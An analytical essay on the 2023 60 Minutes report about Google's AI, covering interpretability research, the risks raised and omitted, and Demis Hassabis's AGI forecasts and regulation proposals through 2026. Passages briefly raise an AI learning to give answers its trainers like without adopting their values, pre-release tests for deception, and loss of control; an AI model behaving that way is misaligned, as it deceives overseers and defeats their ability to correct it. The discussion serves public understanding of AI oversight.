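Searching the training data would not fully explain how PaLM translates a Bengali sentence into English. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently retired from Google, also argued that developers do not fully understand how these systems work, so the claim doesn't depend on Google's word. He made the argument to Pelley in an interview that CBS first broadcast on 8 October 2023. Pelley introduced the subject with the footage of robots playing football, although he said in 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) that Hinton had nothing to do with the robots.

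When Pelley objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton disagreed. He said people had designed the learning algorithm, and that doing so was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". When the algorithm interacts with data, he said, it produces complicated networks that are good at things, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

An engineer can know exactly how training adjusts a connection without knowing what the finished connection is for, just as a biologist can understand natural selection thoroughly without knowing how a particular enzyme works. The term "black box" is slightly misleading, because developers can see what is inside. They can print out every one of PaLM's 540 billion numbers, but the numbers come without any explanation of what they mean.

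Hinton also compared the networks with the brain, as Pichai had. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he says that once a system gets really complicated, we know no more about what is going on in it than in Pelley's brain. But he used the comparison to describe the state of the science, and then called for experiments to understand AI and for government regulation. One can accept both his account of the ignorance and Bender's view of who is responsible, because a company that cannot explain its product has, if anything, more reason to test it before release and deserves more blame if it doesn't.

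### How much of a network researchers can read

Some of the best early evidence came from DeepMind's work on AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Hassabis, took ideas that human players use, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, and tested whether a simple formula could recover each one from the activity inside the network. For many ideas it could, and increasingly so as training went on, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This doesn't show that AlphaZero used those ideas to choose its moves, because information can be present in a network without the network relying on it.

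In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They extracted such ideas from the network and chose chess positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and afterwards did better on new ones. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that people could understand at least some of what the program had learned.

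Language models are larger and deal with a much less tidy subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models produced particular answers. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and other features to produce the answer in the right language. Shared features could help to explain how PaLM translated Bengali after seeing so few translations, though the researchers did not examine PaLM or Bengali. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

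## The risks raised on air and the ones left out

The limits of Google's understanding were only one of the worries in the report. The CBS News transcript also includes these:

| Risk | Who raised it | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and changed jobs | Pelley | Manyika and Pichai | Some occupations will decline and others grow, but more than two-thirds of jobs will change. Pichai expects disruption for "knowledge workers" such as writers and accountants |
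| Invented facts | Pelley | Pichai | All models do this and nobody has solved it, but he expects progress |
| Disinformation and fake video | Pelley; Pichai brought up video | Pichai | AI will make the problem much bigger and could do a lot of harm |
| Hate speech and bias | Pelley, in narration | Nobody | Pelley says Google built filters into Bard |
| Pace of change | Pelley | Pichai and Hassabis | Pichai sees institutions falling behind; Hassabis expects people to adapt |
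| Competition between companies | Pelley, citing unnamed critics | Pichai, indirectly | Very capable AI is coming within ten years, and society needs to adapt |
| Alignment (making AI accord with human values) | Pichai | Pichai | Ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should take part, and it is "not for a company to decide" |
| Whether AI diminishes people | Pelley | Manyika | It adds to what people can do, but raises unsettling questions about who we are |

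Manyika's figure of two-thirds of jobs changing is a poor guide to employment. He gave no date or source for it, and the other third could stay as they are or disappear. A changed job can also employ fewer people. Pichai's example was a radiologist whose AI assistant sorts the day's 100 cases and points out anything the radiologist missed. If the assistant also halved the time each case took, a hospital could do the same work with half as many radiologists, and the job would still count as changed in Manyika's figure. The hospital might equally keep its radiologists and scan more patients.

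Pichai spoke more frankly about invented facts and would not promise that anyone could eliminate them. Google's partial remedy was a "Google it" button that led from Bard to ordinary search. The button helped people who already doubted an answer, but Bard's mistakes looked just like its correct replies. CBS learned only when it checked days later that the five economics books did not exist.

### Two answers about pace

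Pelley asked Pichai whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai said that in one way it was not, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology develops. He said he was still optimistic because more people had started worrying about AI early in its life than about any other technology. Pelley also asked Hassabis whether change would outstrip our ability to adapt. Hassabis didn't think so, calling humans an "infinitely adaptable" species that had adapted "effortlessly" to smartphones.

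Both answers can be true, because Pichai was talking about institutions and Hassabis about people. Someone can learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to pass a law about chatbots. Pichai's answer is more useful because it deals with institutions, which adapt more slowly, though early worry helps only if somebody acts on it. Hassabis's comparison is less convincing, because if AI is as important an invention as he believes, it should be harder to get used to than a phone.

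### The people and questions missing from the report

Pelley interviewed nobody from outside Google. He says in his narration that a few employees had quit, some because they thought Google was introducing AI too slowly and others because they thought it was moving too fast, but none of them appears. He could also have interviewed someone who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI development. More than 1,000 technologists and AI experts had signed it, including Elon Musk, as Bove (2023) recounts in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. An outsider might have improved the report's accuracy as well as its balance. Mitchell caught the error about Bengali within days.

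The report covers catastrophe in a single line of narration. Pelley describes a debate between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who "predict doom", and puts Google "somewhere in the optimistic middle". This leaves out people who think a catastrophe is possible but don't predict one. Many experts held that view. Bove cites a Stanford University survey, published the same month as the broadcast, in which 36% of AI experts said AGI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

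Pelley also opens the report with Pichai's view that AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows". That covers misuse, but a system could also do unintended harm because its makers failed to control it. Pichai came closest to this risk when he brought up alignment and asked how to build systems that share human values. He listed the kinds of people who should help, but did not discuss what might happen if they failed.

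On air, Pelley asks Hassabis five questions, about people's ability to adapt, AlphaZero's creativity, the time AlphaFold saved, its uses, and machine consciousness. None is about misuse or loss of control. The transcript covers only what CBS broadcast, so Pelley may have asked about both and cut the answers. Six months later, in his interview with Hinton, he did discuss the possibility of machines taking over.

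There is still a good case for the report. More than seven million viewers saw Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, concede that nobody fully understood these systems, that they made things up and that fake video would become a bigger problem. Pelley then relayed Pichai's call for regulation, laws to punish abuse and treaties between nations. Critics were already making many of these points, but the points are harder to dismiss when they come from the head of the company selling the product.

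The case against the report is that it was excellent publicity for Google less than a month after the company opened Bard to the public. Pelley says in his own voice that Google was "introducing AI in steps so civilization can get used to it". This was largely Google's explanation, and it fits poorly with his earlier account of a company racing to answer Microsoft. Google may have been both careful and hurried, but nobody independent was there to say which mattered more. Calling for regulation also committed Google to little, because Pichai did not name a particular rule on air. It is also fair to ask why Google alone decided that Bard was ready for the public if AI's values are not for a company to decide.

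The admissions were worth broadcasting, and Pelley deserves credit for checking whether the books Bard recommended existed and for pressing Pichai about releasing a system Google did not understand. Interviewing one person independent of Google would have answered much of the objection.

### What Hassabis said elsewhere in 2023

Three months before the broadcast, Hassabis sounded much more worried. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation. He said that not everyone was thinking about this, and compared the field to experimentalists who often don't realise they are holding "dangerous material". The article also describes a kind of misuse missing from his part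 of *60 Minutes*. Researchers had found that their drug-design system could easily design deadly chemicals instead.

Hassabis gave no date for AGI on *60 Minutes*, but on 2 May, 16 days after the broadcast, he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". According to Bove, he called for careful, controlled experiments to find out what the systems do. He also promised that DeepMind's work on AGI would not endanger civilisation any time soon, because the company's current priority was to build AI into more products. This is weak reassurance, since the companies were racing to release products.

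At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed it. He could consistently believe that people would adapt to most of the changes AI brought and that it might still cause human extinction, but *60 Minutes* viewers had heard only about adaptation.

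### Pelley's return in 2025

Pelley interviewed Hassabis again for a report that CBS broadcast in April 2025. This time, Hassabis's main concerns included the risks missing from his part of the 2023 report. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* lists his fear that bad actors will use AI for harm and his concern about keeping control of systems as they become more autonomous and powerful. The article also says that companies competing for dominance might neglect safety. Hassabis wanted the leading companies and countries to coordinate on safety limits.

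He also thought that developers could give AI systems values, "much in the way that you would teach a child". Children and AI systems both learn partly from examples, but a child has a great deal in common with its parents before any teaching starts. Researchers can read only part of a network, so they cannot easily tell whether it has adopted a value or has learned to give the answers its trainers like. A child can fool a parent in the same way, but an AI system can run on thousands of computers at once.

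Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. He also said the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade, so he was still as hopeful about the benefits even though he now spoke more openly about the dangers.

### Racing, regulation and timing in 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before stepping down, he had moved his forecast for AGI earlier. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AGI was only a few years off, apparently meaning 2030 plus or minus a year (the automatic transcript reads "20, 30"). In October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three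 Years*.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Stanford talk, 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The latest range ends before the 2025 range begins, a large change in 18 months. It still fits the 2023 forecast, but that forecast was so wide that a later range could hardly have fallen outside it. Hassabis also has money at stake. At Stanford he suggested that some of the industry's claims about AI may have ulterior motives, such as raising money. His own drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the October interview. His financial interest does not make his forecast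 wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence about timing.

Hassabis has since dropped the comparison with smartphones. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AGI is much more like electricity or fire than the internet or mobile phones. He is still confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he says we are not doing now. This view is much closer to the mismatch Pichai described in 2023 than to Hassabis's own answer to Pelley.

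He sees the main obstacle as a race between companies on top of a race between countries. He told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best researchers could check each other's work. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but specialised programs such as AlphaFold would have brought benefits in the meantime. Chatbots ended that hope by turning AI into a valuable commercial product. He said he had worried about such a race for 10 or 15 years, so he was already worried when Pelley filmed him.

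Hassabis calls the labs' position a prisoners' dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs score 3 points each if both take extra time over safety, and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 1. Each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3. A rule that took 2 points from any lab that rushed would make being careful the better choice whatever the other lab did.

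His essay proposes a body that could eventually impose such a rule. The United States would set it up under federal oversight, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and the industry would probably fund most of it. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

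The voluntary stage is the weak part because, by Hassabis's own reasoning, a lab that skips it gains an advantage. Compulsory tests would fix this for releases in the United States, but a lab could still train a more dangerous model and use it internally. A slowdown could deal with that too, but the essay does not say who would order one or what evidence they would need.

Hassabis came closer to endorsing an actual slowdown on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that labs should pace their development of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Hassabis wrote on X, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". The post did not commit Google to anything. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't,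 he said, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His suspicion is reasonable, but a lab's refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence for it, because in a prisoners' dilemma even a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has good reason not to go first. Amodei raised a similar problem between countries, warning that Chinese projects would overtake American labs that slowed by more than their lead.

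According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that laws made in haste, before people understand the technology, are almost bound to be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. At Stanford he said that a rule written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports that on 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI very important. These views are compatible if he wants a technical body that revises its tests every few months and distrusts detailed laws that take years to change.

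His forecast for AGI makes this plan hard to carry out. If AGI arrives by late 2029, governments and labs have at most three years to create the body, try out its tests, make them compulsory and persuade other countries to join. Waiting until the technology is well understood would take longer, and Hassabis says progress is outpacing understanding.
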